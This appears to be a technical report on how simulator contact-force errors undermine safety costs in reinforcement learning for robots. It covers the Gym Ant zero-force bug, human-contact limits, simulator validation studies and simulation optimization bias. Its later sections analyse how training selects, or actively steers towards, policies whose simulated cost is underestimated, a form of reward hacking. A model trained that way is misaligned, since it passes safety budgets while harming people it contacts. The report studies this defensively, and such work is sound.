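The Ant and Humanoid tasks from OpenAI's Gym library reward simulated robots for moving forward and subtract a contact cost when external forces on the robot are large. This cost is a penalty rather than a constraint with a budget, but its calculation starts from the same kind of force reading.

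In June 2019, pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the Ant's state were always zero. These were the contact forces, and some should have been nonzero because the Ant was walking on the floor.

Another user found the cause in MuJoCo's changelog for version 2.0. Earlier versions had always run a function that fills in the external force on each body. Version 2.0 ran it only if the robot's model contained a force-related sensor or the user called the function directly. The contact solver still computed the forces that held the robots up, but the field that Gym read stayed at zero. Gym calculated the contact cost by squaring the values in that field and multiplying them by a weight, so it subtracted nothing from the reward.

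Fixing the problem took much longer than diagnosing it. In November 2019, Gym's maintainers chose to require an older version of MuJoCo for these tasks. *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext* noted that many people used version 2 anyway, and proposed that the Python interface to MuJoCo run the missing function automatically. In February 2022, JamesKCS reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was zero across 10 million random actions. Going back to MuJoCo 1.5 restored nonzero forces.

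The fourth version of the tasks moved to a new interface but did not fully solve the problem. Ant now left out the contact cost unless the user turned it on, according to *Ant*, documentation from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor. The foundation's *Humanoid* describes a bug that kept the cost at zero in that task. The fifth version, which the maintainers announced in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, calculates the cost correctly.

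The fault probably changed the robots' behaviour only a little, because the penalty is small even when it works. Ant limits each force component to between −1 and 1 before squaring it. With 78 components and a weight of 0.0005, the penalty can't exceed 0.039 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for staying healthy. Because of the limit, the restored reading would also be a poor measure of impact, although it is correct. The Ant weighs about 8.9 N, or 2.2 N per foot when it stands on all four, so standing already puts the upward force on each foot above the limit, and stamping adds little to the penalty.

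The same fault would do more damage under a safety budget. A cost that is always zero satisfies any budget, so the constraint would not affect training, and the logs would show perfect compliance. The program would not crash, and an engineer would have little reason to investigate a cost of zero because a careful policy should also score zero.

Users can still run into this problem. In a more recent user report, *Clarification on Why cfrc_ext Remains Zero Despite Nonzero Contact Forces*, the external-force field read zero while a separate MuJoCo function gave 276 N for the force pressing two bodies together at one contact. The report also gives a sideways force of 145 N there, for a total of about 312 N. A missing call to the function that fills this field would explain the zeros, though the user also asked whether contacts within the robot might cancel out. Reading the contacts directly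 avoids both possibilities, but the engineer still has to decide whether to count sideways force.

### Force-reporting faults in PhysX

PhysX has had several reporting faults of its own. NVIDIA has withdrawn the link force sensors whose readings it called implausible, and in its list of limitations it also calls the solver forces at robot joints implausible. It recommends using contact force reports or the "incoming joint force", the force passing through a joint into the next part of the robot.

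That joint force is useful for imitating a real load cell, but it combines contact forces with the weight of the arm beyond the joint and the forces needed to accelerate it. A robot could therefore exceed a limit on this reading by swinging its arm quickly through empty air. It could also lean on a jar and stay below the limit if the arm's weight happens to offset the push.

NVIDIA lists deformable bodies and particles among the materials that have no contact reports, so an engineer who replaces a rigid dummy with soft simulated flesh may make the motion more realistic but lose the safety reading. Custom shapes, which can include cylinders and cones, lack contact data only in the interface that training programs use to read forces on the graphics processor. NVIDIA suggests using other shapes instead.

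NVIDIA's documentation for Isaac Gym, its older simulator for robot learning, describes net contact forces on triangle meshes (surfaces made of triangles) as "known to be unreliable". It explains that contact with triangle edges can greatly reduce the reported force, or remove it altogether, in some simulation steps. Uneven ground for walking robots is often a triangle mesh, so the simulator could fail to report the force when a foot strikes the ground too hard.

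User reports describe similar problems, though nobody has confirmed the causes. In *Noisy net contact force on uneven mesh terrain*, a user put a plain cube on uneven ground and got noisy forces on both the CPU and the GPU. *Robot sometimes(!) driving through obstacles* describes collisions that worked about 80% of the time. Otherwise, the robot's base drove straight through the obstacle and the contact report showed nothing. The user first saw the problem after a software upgrade, and larger memory buffers didn't fix it.

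If that account is right, the main fault is a dynamics error. The engine never simulated a collision between the robot and the obstacle, so the empty contact report was accurate for the simulated motion. The effect on a safety cost is still the same. Suppose a policy should have a collision cost of 0.12 per run, and the simulator misses a fifth of it at random. The measured cost is then 0.096, and the policy meets a budget of 0.1.

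### What human-contact limits require

Even an accurate force value doesn't show whether the contact hurt anyone. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that a safety constraint only moves the problem of defining good behaviour from the reward to the cost function, where mistakes can still produce unsafe robots. They reply that separating the cost from the reward makes the problem easier. For example, a cost for hitting people should remain useful whatever the robot is building. Researchers could learn such costs from human data, but someone still has to decide what counts as hitting a person too hard.

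For industrial robots, contact limits usually come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 now includes its content. The specification gives force limits for 12 regions of the body and pressure limits for 29 points on it. It also distinguishes clamping from a brief hit after which the body part can recoil. For most of the body, a brief hit may reach twice the clamping limit, but this higher limit doesn't apply to the skull, forehead and face.

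The specification also gives an approximate stiffness for each region. Engineers simulating contact with people can use these values instead of choosing ones to suit the solver. The table shows the earlier collision, with an effective mass of 2 kg at 0.5 m/s, for four regions.

| Body region | Stiffness | Peak force | Clamping limit | Brief-hit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen | 10,000 N/m | 71 N | 110 N | 220 N |
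| Upper arm | 30,000 N/m | 122 N | 150 N | 300 N |
| Hand | 75,000 N/m | 194 N | 140 N | 280 N |
| Skull and forehead | 150,000 N/m | 274 N | 130 N | none |

The same robot movement can be acceptable against the abdomen but well over the limit against the forehead. Against the hand, it may be acceptable only if the robot doesn't trap the hand. A single clamping threshold of 150 N for the whole body would be too strict for the thigh, where the limit is 220 N, and far too lenient for the face, where it is 65 N.

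Peak force also depends on effective mass. The figures in the table are for a body part that can't move away, so all of the robot's 2 kg counts. A free hand has a mass of only about 0.6 kg, which reduces the effective mass to 0.46 kg and the peak force to 93 N. A simulation that fixes a person's hands in place therefore overstates the danger of contact in open space, while one that always lets them move freely understates the danger of trapping them against a tabletop.

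Simulators can supply some of these quantities. Most can report the force between a chosen pair of bodies, so an engineer can build a dummy from separate parts and give each its own limit. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2025) records that its contact sensor can now select any body together with everything attached to it. This makes it easy to monitor a whole arm, but selecting the upper arm this way would also include the forearm and hand, which have different limits.

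Pressure is harder to compute because point contacts have no area. Newton's documentation describes how to replace MuJoCo's usual contact detection with one that supports hydroelastic contact. The resulting pressure still depends on how soft the engineer makes each body and on whether the robot model includes its edges and bolts.

Safety Gym's vase cost and a speed limit both leave out contact force and pressure. ContactRL measures the maximum force on a human hand, but not the pressure. Even a simulator that computed every quantity in ISO/TS 15066 would miss harms that the specification doesn't cover. Its pressure limits come from tests in which 100 adult volunteers indicated when pressure began to hurt. They don't cover children, or a light push that knocks someone off a ladder.

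## How well contact models match real impacts

The most reliable way to check a simulated collision is to reproduce it in a laboratory. Researchers have done this with tossed cubes, dropped shapes, a jumping robot and a robot arm, and simulators often predict the motion after impact well. But most of these experiments recorded only motion, and checking a force limit requires knowing the impact force.

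### Cube tosses and robot landings

Acosta and colleagues compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They gave each simulated cube the real cube's starting position and velocity and compared the two paths over the whole toss. They used a program to search for the stiffness, damping and friction that gave each engine its lowest average error.

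| | Drake | MuJoCo | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position error (% of cube width) | 13.5 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| Mean rotation error | 16.5° | 21.7° | 16.5° |
| Fitted friction coefficient | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

On average, the simulated cube was 1.4 to 2.5 cm away from the real one. These are best-case figures, because the team tuned and scored each engine on the same tosses. Reusing the tosses probably made the errors look only slightly smaller, since there were just three parameters to fit to 550 tosses. Errors are likely to be larger when the contact settings are left untuned.

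The rotation error also varies widely between tosses. Its standard deviation is 20 to 21 degrees, about as large as the mean or larger, so a minority of bad tosses accounts for much of the error. The cube usually landed with almost no bounce, and the engines reproduced those landings well. When it did bounce, Drake and Bullet made it rebound too little. Occasionally the simulated cube slid while the real one bounced and settled on a different face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but it also sank deeper into the table. For a jar on a shelf, whether it slides or topples matters far more than a centimetre of average error.

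For some tosses, none of the three engines matched the real motion. Acosta and colleagues found no property that clearly distinguished these tosses from the rest, although many involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction.

A tilt test on the real cube and table gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the best-fit value is little more than half that in Drake and double it in Bullet. The cube's path is sensitive to friction, so these values are not arbitrary. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine may need a different coefficient to compensate for effects it leaves out. A parameter can therefore fit the data without matching the physical quantity it is named after. Keeping the real cube sliding takes a push of about 0.65 N, but the fitted values imply 0.36 N in Drake and 1.3 N in Bullet. A team that tunes friction on tosses and then limits the force of gentle pushes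 will carry this error into its force limits.

Stiffness is a bigger problem for a force limit, because the tosses barely constrain it. Above a certain threshold, changing the stiffness made little difference to the error in any engine. This is expected, because the motion after a short contact depends on the total impulse and hardly at all on how the force rose and fell. The recordings also had only 148 frames per second, so a contact lasting 2 milliseconds could fall entirely between two frames. But peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, so two stiffness settings that differ tenfold could match the tosses about equally well and still give peak forces that differ threefold.

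The tuned engines predict different peak forces. Suppose the cube lands on one corner at 1 m/s, with its centre of mass directly above. Putting the fitted values into each engine's contact law gives a peak of roughly 60 N in Drake and 20 N in MuJoCo, so this landing would violate a 30 N limit in Drake but not in MuJoCo. Acosta and colleagues likewise observed that MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces. They didn't measure the real force, so the tosses can't show which engine is closer to it.

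The second test used 22 jumps by the two-legged robot Cassie. The researchers started each simulation just before landing, applied the motor torques measured on the real robot, and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 milliseconds. They left out Bullet, which has no built-in way to represent the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. Drake and MuJoCo both closely matched the vertical speed of the robot's body, including how quickly it changed during the impact. MuJoCo had a lower weighted error score than Drake (30.0 against 38.0), the reverse of the cube result. But the two engines used slightly different models of Cassie's legs, so the contact model may not be the reason.

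Again, many settings worked. MuJoCo's error hardly depended on stiffness, and friction made little difference in either engine because the feet mostly didn't slip. Drake's fitted damping was at the top of the search range, so the best value may be higher.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that extensive tuning of contact parameters is unnecessary, since a wide range of values gives accurate motion. This helps someone designing a jump, but it is a problem for someone enforcing a force limit, because the same data do not determine the peak force. They also tried NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, which did not let users change its contact softness at the time, and found its accuracy on their data "quite poor".

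### Rigid impact models

A simpler kind of contact model treats an impact as instantaneous and predicts only the velocities just after it. *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) tested six such models on real drops. A robot released flat objects between two lubricated sheets of glass, which kept the motion in one plane, and cameras tracked the objects at 250 frames per second. Of 2,000 drops, 1,718 passed the checks for missing frames and other faults.

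Each model has two parameters, a friction coefficient and a coefficient of restitution. Fitting the models to the same drops gave friction coefficients from 0.062 to 0.120 and coefficients of restitution from 0.484 to 0.558, depending on the model. The researchers then fitted one of the models to each drop separately. The best values varied widely and depended on how the object hit the surface. The researchers note that practitioners rarely take this dependence into account. For a significant number of drops, no values of the two parameters could reproduce the measured impulse.

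Backspin is one reason. During a real impact, an object's contact point sometimes reverses its sliding direction. None of the six models can reproduce this reversal, though all of them can bring the sliding to a stop.

In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) calculated the smallest error any rigid model could achieve, to find out how much of the error came from the particular models. For each drop, they chose the impulse that best explained the observed outcome, subject to three rules: the surface can only push, the bodies can't pass through each other, and the impact can't add energy. Some error remained even though they chose the impulse after seeing the outcome, because a real contact covers a small area and can twist the object, while a rigid contact acts at a point.

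The same paper explains that an impact contains no information about friction if the contact point sticks, because a higher friction coefficient would have given exactly the same result. Engineers therefore can't use data from firm footholds, like most of Cassie's landings, to predict when a foot will slip.

A robot arm is harder to test because its joints flex. Aouaj, Padois and Saccon (2020), in *Predicting the Post-Impact Velocity of a Robotic Arm via Rigid Multibody Models*, had a seven-joint KUKA arm strike a hardwood table with a metal ball at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s. They predicted the joint velocities after the impact with

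v_after = (I − M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹J) v_before

M describes the arm's inertia, I is the identity matrix, and J converts joint velocities into the ball's speed perpendicular to the table. The formula changes the joint velocities just enough to stop the ball moving into the table, and divides the change among the joints according to inertia. It assumes no friction and no bounce.

The real arm shook for about 100 milliseconds after each impact, which a rigid model can't reproduce. The researchers fitted a decaying oscillation to the measured velocity, subtracted it, and compared what was left with the prediction. Over 18 impacts, the predicted sliding speed was off by 8 mm/s on average, or 7.3%. (Two of the 18 published results, for different speeds, are identical, so one may be a copying error.)

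This accuracy is good for planning a motion, but it is little evidence that the model predicts force well. A model that treats impact as instantaneous gives an impulse but no finite peak force, and the filtering removes the vibration after the impact. Aouaj and colleagues also simulated a simple flexible robot with a springy contact and again with a perfectly hard one. The two motions were almost indistinguishable on the side where a real robot has its motor and position sensor. A team that checks a simulator only against joint readings could therefore get the contact stiffness badly wrong without noticing.

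### Comparing engines with one another

Comparisons between engines are easier to run than experiments, and people sometimes cite them as evidence of accuracy. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015), Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. They first ran each engine with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond to produce a reference, then lengthened the step and measured how far the engine's results drifted from its own reference. They explicitly excluded differences from reality.

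In their hardest test, a simulated arm with 35 degrees of freedom grasped a capsule and swung it around. They looked for the longest time step at which the hand still held on:

| Engine | Longest time step |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 1/4 ms |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms |

Havok is missing from the table because the team could not get a working finger controller for it. In every engine listed, the simulated hand held the capsule when the time step was short enough. At longer time steps, in the paper's words, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model" in which the hand drops it.

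MuJoCo was also the most self-consistent engine overall. Erez and colleagues disclose that they developed MuJoCo, and all of these engines have changed since. More importantly, a self-consistent engine can still converge on the wrong answer. Six years later, MuJoCo had the largest errors of the three engines on the cube tosses.

In *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues rebuilt the contact solvers of several engines inside one program, so that differences in collision detection or robot modelling could not affect the comparison. They judged the solvers against the textbook laws of rigid contact and friction, again without real measurements. A simulated four-legged robot walked at nearly the same speed with every solver on flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged, so agreement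 on easy ground did not predict agreement on rough, slippery ground.

Their most important result for safety is that a simulator can produce the correct motion with incorrect contact forces. When a rigid body touches a surface at several points, many different sets of contact forces can produce the same motion. In their test with a cube at rest, some solvers added sideways forces at the corners that cancelled one another out. The cube correctly stayed still, but the individual forces were artefacts of the solver.

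Suppose a 40 kg robot base stands on four rigid legs at the corners of a square, with one foot resting on somebody's hand. Each foot might carry 98 N, or two diagonally opposite feet might carry 196 N each and the other two nothing. Both distributions satisfy rigid-body mechanics, and the base is motionless in both. But the clamping limit for a hand is 140 N, so the first passes, while the second fails if the hand is under a loaded foot. In reality, slight differences in leg length and the softness of the hand would determine the load on each foot. A physics engine can compute a single answer by making its contacts slightly soft, but Le Lidec and colleagues regard the softness in MuJoCo as a numerical device with no physical purpose. Because the base is motionless under either distribution, comparing simulated and real motion can't show whether the engine gives the right force on the hand.

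### Correcting simulators with real collisions

A program might learn from data whatever standard contact models miss about an impact. Fazeli and colleagues trained statistical models on their drops, and these predicted velocities better than any of the six standard models. The trained models that assumed rigid point contact still couldn't beat the theoretical bound. Those that could also predict a twist beat it but needed about three times as many drops.

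Jiang, Sun and Liu (2018), in *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation*, used neural networks for only two parts of the contact model. One network predicts whether a contact will stick, slide or separate, and the other predicts the friction if it slides. Ordinary equations compute everything else, so a network's mistake can't make a box sink into the floor. In simulated throws of a box, the average error in its final position was about 5% of the average distance travelled. The error was 63% for a network that predicted the whole impulse directly, despite more training data.

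However, all of that data came from another simulator, so the experiment shows that the method can copy a contact model, but not whether it would match real impacts more closely. Jiang and colleagues planned to collect real data by throwing a detached robot foot or hand at a surface, without risking the rest of the robot.

In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 100,000 collisions simulated in MuJoCo. They then had a robot arm strike a real block, and used only ten of the hits to estimate friction and damping and to adjust the network slightly. In the finished simulator, the network replaces MuJoCo whenever the two objects collide.

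The researchers kept back another 100 real hits for each combination of material and table surface, and counted how often a prediction came within 10% of the measured result:

| Block | MuJoCo, tuned | Network trained on ten real hits only | Network trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cylinder | 64% | 42% | 76% |
| Square | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| Triangle | 49% | 36% | 54% |

Training a network on ten real hits alone did not work, but adding those hits improved a network already trained on MuJoCo data. The corrected model still missed the 10% threshold on nearly half the hits to the square and triangular blocks. He et al. attribute the large errors in these blocks' final orientation mainly to inaccurate modelling of the friction that resists spinning.

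The amounts of data differ greatly between methods:

| Method | Real impacts used | Simulated samples used |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter rigid model (Fazeli and colleagues) | about 50 | none |
| Learned rigid model (Fazeli and colleagues) | about 100 | none |
| Learned model with twisting (Fazeli and colleagues) | about 300 | none |
| Networks plus equations (Jiang and colleagues) | none | about 150,000 |
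| Pre-trained network (He and colleagues) | 10 per setting | 100,000 |

However, CLASH needs another ten hits for each different material or surface, and a new shape also requires retraining the network. A robot working on a shelf of assorted jars would therefore need many sets of hits.

CLASH also makes a force-based safety cost harder to compute. Its network predicts the velocities after a collision directly from those before it, without computing the contact force. The simulated motion becomes more accurate, but the simulator has no force reading for that collision unless engineers add a separate estimate. They could calculate the impulse from the change in velocity, but to estimate the peak force they would also need to know how long the contact lasted.

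### Experiments that measure force

In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) directly compared simulated and real force. They sent the same three-tap command to a robot finger in MuJoCo and to the real finger, which tapped a surface fitted with a force sensor. They matched the starting position, controller settings and effort limit, but the two force curves still differed by 5.3 N (root mean square).

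MuJoCo's 5.3 N error is large for this hand. When the same robot carried cardboard boxes, each finger's target force was about 6 N, enough to hold the box without crushing it. A simulation with that much error could hardly be used to distinguish a good grip from a damaging one. However, the error figure doesn't show whether MuJoCo's forces were too high or too low overall, and the test covered only one finger and one sequence of taps. Cha and colleagues also note that flexible hardware and the motors' response may have contributed, so the contact model may not account for all of the error.

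The experiments also measured harm, which is even rarer. With fixed finger commands, the real robot placed the box successfully in all ten trials, but a taped seam came apart in three of them. With force feedback, it placed all ten boxes undamaged. The results show that a robot can complete its task every time and still do damage that its success rate doesn't reflect. Both sets of trials took place on hardware, so they don't show whether a simulator would have predicted the seam failures.

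*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) models contact with people using a soft-surfaced medical-care manikin. The researchers recorded force and indentation as a robot arm pressed on the manikin's forearm and abdomen. They then adjusted the simulation until its curves matched. Unlike the tosses and drops, this ties simulated stiffness to a measured force, but the match isn't an independent test because the simulation was fitted to the same data. The researchers didn't measure how the surface recovered after a push, so they make no claim about lost energy. They also reused the forearm settings for the upper arm without checking them, and warn that a manikin's upper arm may differ from human tissue.

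Some checks on simulated forces need no hardware. When a gripper holds an object still, the upward forces from its fingers must add up to the object's weight. *GS-Playground* (2026), which describes a simulator for robots that learn from camera images, includes a test of this kind. In that test, MuJoCo's reported forces oscillated widely with its basic Euler integrator but stayed close to the object's weight with another of its integrators. A safety metric based on peak force would count those oscillations as violations, even though the object was still. The test is easy enough to run on any simulator, but it covers only a steady hold, so a simulator could pass it and still get impacts wrong.

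Much recent validation still relies on motion. *GRIP* (2025), a dataset of simulated grasps, replays real grasps of four soft 3D-printed objects in simulation and compares the objects' positions and the bending of the gripper's fingers. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots with detailed models of contact, motors and sensors, includes no comparison with a physical robot. It suggests impact impulse, peak pressure and accumulated slip as possible measures of rough handling, but leaves open which of these can identify damage without penalising the force a job requires.

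### Motions that an optimiser chooses

Even a well-measured force would apply only to the kind of contact tested. The cube tosses and drops sampled a range of impacts, and the average error weights them equally, but a trained policy may repeat a single kind of contact thousands of times. If an engine simulates 95% of tosses well and 5% badly, its average error will look acceptable, but if a policy relies on a contact from the bad 5%, the engine will simulate that contact badly on every reach.

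Some contacts may be missing from the data. When a forearm slowly wedges a jar against a divider, the outcome depends on sustained squeezing and on friction at two surfaces at once. Cube tosses test neither, so a stiffness fitted to them gives little assurance that the model is accurate for the wedge. Learned models have the same weakness, though it is often harder to see. Jiang and colleagues state that they expect collisions in use to be no stronger or weaker than those in training, but an optimiser may produce collisions outside that range unless engineers build it in as a limit.

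CLASH provides some direct evidence, because He and colleagues let optimisers choose the strikes and then carried them out on the real arm. In one test, a search program picked where and how fast to hit a block so that it would stop at a target. For the half-cylinder block, the average distance from the target was 2.5 cm with MuJoCo and 1.6 cm with the corrected simulator. With the network trained on ten real hits alone, it was 3.6 cm, which was worse than MuJoCo with no correction.

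In the other test, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train policies that pushed the half-cylinder along three routes with repeated strikes. The reward penalised knocking it out of a marked safe area, so this is the closest of these experiments to a safety constraint. The policy trained in MuJoCo completed 7 of 30 real runs, and the one trained in the corrected simulator completed 18. This suggests that a correction learned from ten ordinary hits carries over to strikes chosen by an optimiser, at least for the same block and kind of strike. But the researchers tested only one policy from each simulator, and training runs vary by chance, so the true benefit could be smaller or larger.

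The better policy still failed in 12 of its 30 runs. He et al. note that a single strike can send the block out of the safe area even when it looks stable in simulation, but they don't report how many of the failures happened that way.

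## Why training selects simulator errors

Training keeps the policies with the best simulated scores, which favours policies that score better in simulation than they would in the real world. Even if the simulator's errors cancel out across all policies, the score of the policy that training selects is therefore probably too high.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimization bias. They consider a policy trained on n simulators whose parameters are drawn at random. Let J(θ) be the expected reward of a policy with parameters θ, averaged over the full distribution of simulators, and let Ĵ(θ) be its average over the n simulators drawn. If the policy is chosen before the draw, Ĵ(θ) is correct on average, so E[Ĵ(θ)] = J(θ), where E is the average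 over possible draws of the n simulators.

The bias appears when a team uses the estimates to choose. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any given policy, so its average is at least J(θ). This holds for every policy, including the truly best one, which gives

E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ max J(θ)

The policy with the highest estimated score tends to look better than the best policy really is, even when no single estimate is biased. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the average estimates.

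For a safety cost, lower is better and the inequality turns round. If Ĉ(θ) is an unbiased estimate of the true cost C(θ), then

E[min Ĉ(θ)] ≤ min C(θ)

On average, the lowest loss in simulation is at or below the lowest loss that any policy can really achieve. In a toy example by Muratore and colleagues, a person who is on Mars or Venus, but doesn't know which, sets a catapult's spring to keep the flight as low as possible. With 30 random draws of the planet, the lowest simulated height was about 0.91 m below the lowest achievable height.

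The bias shrinks as the number of simulators grows. An average over 31 simulators is also the average of 31 smaller averages, each of which leaves out one simulator. A single policy tuned to all 31 can't score higher on average than separate policies tuned to each smaller set, so the expected simulated optimum becomes less inflated. But this helps only if the real world resembles the sampled simulators. Muratore and colleagues assume that it does, but say nobody can guarantee it. If every simulator leaves out a bolt head on the robot's forearm, adding more simulators makes the estimate steadier but doesn't correct the error caused by the missing bolt head.

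They also tested policies on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Most policies trained with domain randomization worked. These results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that selection caused the failures. The researchers suspect that a wrong friction value caused the ball failures, and that error could also have caused a policy to fail if it hadn't been selected for its performance in simulation.

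An error must also affect a policy's score consistently across runs to bias which policy training selects. Random flicker in a force reading mostly averages out over thousands of runs. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues show in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) that, for a basic training algorithm, random reward errors with an average of zero make the updates noisier but not biased. A bolt head missing from the simulator is missing in every run, so its effect doesn't average out. Flicker can still mislead a team that saves many versions of a policy and keeps the one with the best score over a few test runs, but testing that version again on fresh runs removes the bias from its score.

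### Twenty unsafe policies

Suppose the safety cost is the number of steps in a run at which the arm exceeds its force limit. The budget is 25, and every candidate policy has a true cost of 30, so all of them are unsafe. The simulator's estimate for each policy is off by an independent random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

A candidate looks safe if its error is −5 or lower. An error that far below the mean, one standard deviation or more, has a probability of 16%. With 20 candidates, the probability that none looks safe is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so the probability that at least one looks safe is about 97%.

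| Candidates | Chance that at least one looks safe | Average of the lowest simulated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30.0 |
| 5 | 58% | 24.2 |
| 20 | 97% | 20.7 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 17.5 |

The true cost of the winner is 30 in every row.

Adding some safe policies to the pool doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten of the 20 candidates are safe beyond doubt, but the ten unsafe ones earn more reward. Training selects the highest-reward policy that looks safe, so it picks an unsafe one whenever the simulator wrongly rates any of the ten as safe, which happens 82% of the time.

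Averaging over several simulators helps a lot if their errors are independent. With four simulators, the standard deviation of the averaged error halves to 2.5, and the chance that at least one of the 20 unsafe candidates looks safe drops from 97% to 37%. With sixteen, that chance is below 0.1%.

Real simulator errors are rarely independent, though. Two policies that touch the jar in nearly the same way have nearly the same error, so thousands of training updates may amount to only a few independent candidates. If the errors of the 20 candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one looks safe is about 65%. If all 20 share exactly the same error, the chance falls back to 16%, but if one looks safe, they all do.

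If a simulator's contact stiffness is too low, it underestimates contact forces for every policy, so an unsafe policy can pass the safety metric even if training did not select it for exploiting the error.

### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

A safety budget makes underestimates of cost more dangerous because the best policy usually uses the whole budget, leaving no margin for error. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every policy with the highest possible reward exceeds the budget d, the best policy within the budget has an expected cost of exactly d.

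The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose a cautious policy has an expected cost of 15, against a budget of 25, while a reckless policy earns more reward but has an expected cost of 45. A robot that chose at random before each run, using the reckless policy one time in three, would have an expected cost of ⅔ × 15 + ⅓ × 45 = 25. It would stay within the budget and earn more reward than the cautious policy, so the cautious policy can't be the best one. The same argument rules out any other policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

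If the simulator underestimates cost by 3, a policy with a simulated cost of 15 still meets the safety limit, but one with a simulated cost of 25 exceeds it, because its real cost is 28. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that errors in predicted reward do no damage as long as they preserve the ranking of actions, but errors in cost can matter even then, because training compares cost with a fixed number. Adding 10 to every policy's simulated reward doesn't change their ranking, but subtracting 10 from every policy's simulated cost changes which policies count as safe.

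The budget also limits only the harm that the simulator counts. In the jar example, the budget was 0.1 per reach. Suppose wedging the forearm speeds up every reach and should add 1 to the cost each time, but the simulator adds nothing. The best simulated policy may then wedge the forearm on every reach and still use the full 0.1 on other contacts. Its real cost would be 1.1 per reach, eleven times the budget.

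Many training algorithms approach the budget by means of a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on cost. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises J(π) − λC(π), and adjusts the price as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η scales each adjustment to λ. If the policy's cost exceeds the budget, λ grows and strengthens the penalty for unsafe behaviour, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If the cost is below the budget, λ shrinks and riskier behaviour becomes worthwhile again. With η = 0.01 and a budget of 25, a cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. λ can settle above zero only where the cost equals the budget.

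This rule uses the simulated cost. If the simulator underestimates every policy's cost by 5, λ settles at a value where the simulated cost is 25 and the real cost is 30. If the simulated cost stays at zero, as it did for Ant and Humanoid, λ falls to zero.

In practice, training doesn't always push a policy to the cost limit. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and a neural network may be unable to represent the best policy. Fan and colleagues note that standard algorithms often stop below the limit, which leaves an unplanned safety margin. Their algorithm deliberately raises a policy's cost when it is below the limit. On a simulated navigation task, it earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the algorithms they compared it with. In a simulator that underestimates cost, this kind of improvement would use up the margin that had been protecting the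 real robot.

### Steering towards the errors

In the example with 20 candidates, each policy's error is a matter of luck. But a robot's actions determine which contacts it makes, so training can also move a policy step by step towards contacts that the simulator gets wrong. Write the simulated cost as

Ĉ(π) = C(π) + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. Training sees only the sum. Suppose that turning the forearm slightly towards the divider raises the true cost by 1, but lowers e by 3 because more of the opposing forces cancel in the reading. The simulated cost falls by 2, so training makes the change and then tries more of the same. This is active search, and it can produce errors far larger than those of a typical policy.

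Koos and colleagues suggested as early as 2010 that the solutions that score highest in simulation often rely on phenomena the simulator models poorly, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues.

Luck and active search should have different effects as training continues. If luck alone produces the gap between the winner's true and simulated cost, and the errors are independent and normal, the expected gap grows very slowly, from 9.3 with 20 candidates to 24.3 with a million. The winner's real cost stays at 30, so more selection lowers the simulated cost without making the robot more dangerous. A larger policy class adds candidates, so it also widens the gap slowly.

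Under active search, the real cost can rise while the simulated cost falls or stays at the budget. The real cost can also jump when the policy starts making a new kind of contact. Enlarging the policy class matters more here because it can make new errors reachable. For example, a policy that can't rotate the forearm will never learn the wedge, however long it trains.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general proof that such errors are hard to rule out. The paper calls two models of the world exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is a weaker condition than exploitation as this report defines it, since it doesn't require training to find either policy. If the set of policies includes at least one policy and every small variation of it, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every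 policy the same score. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

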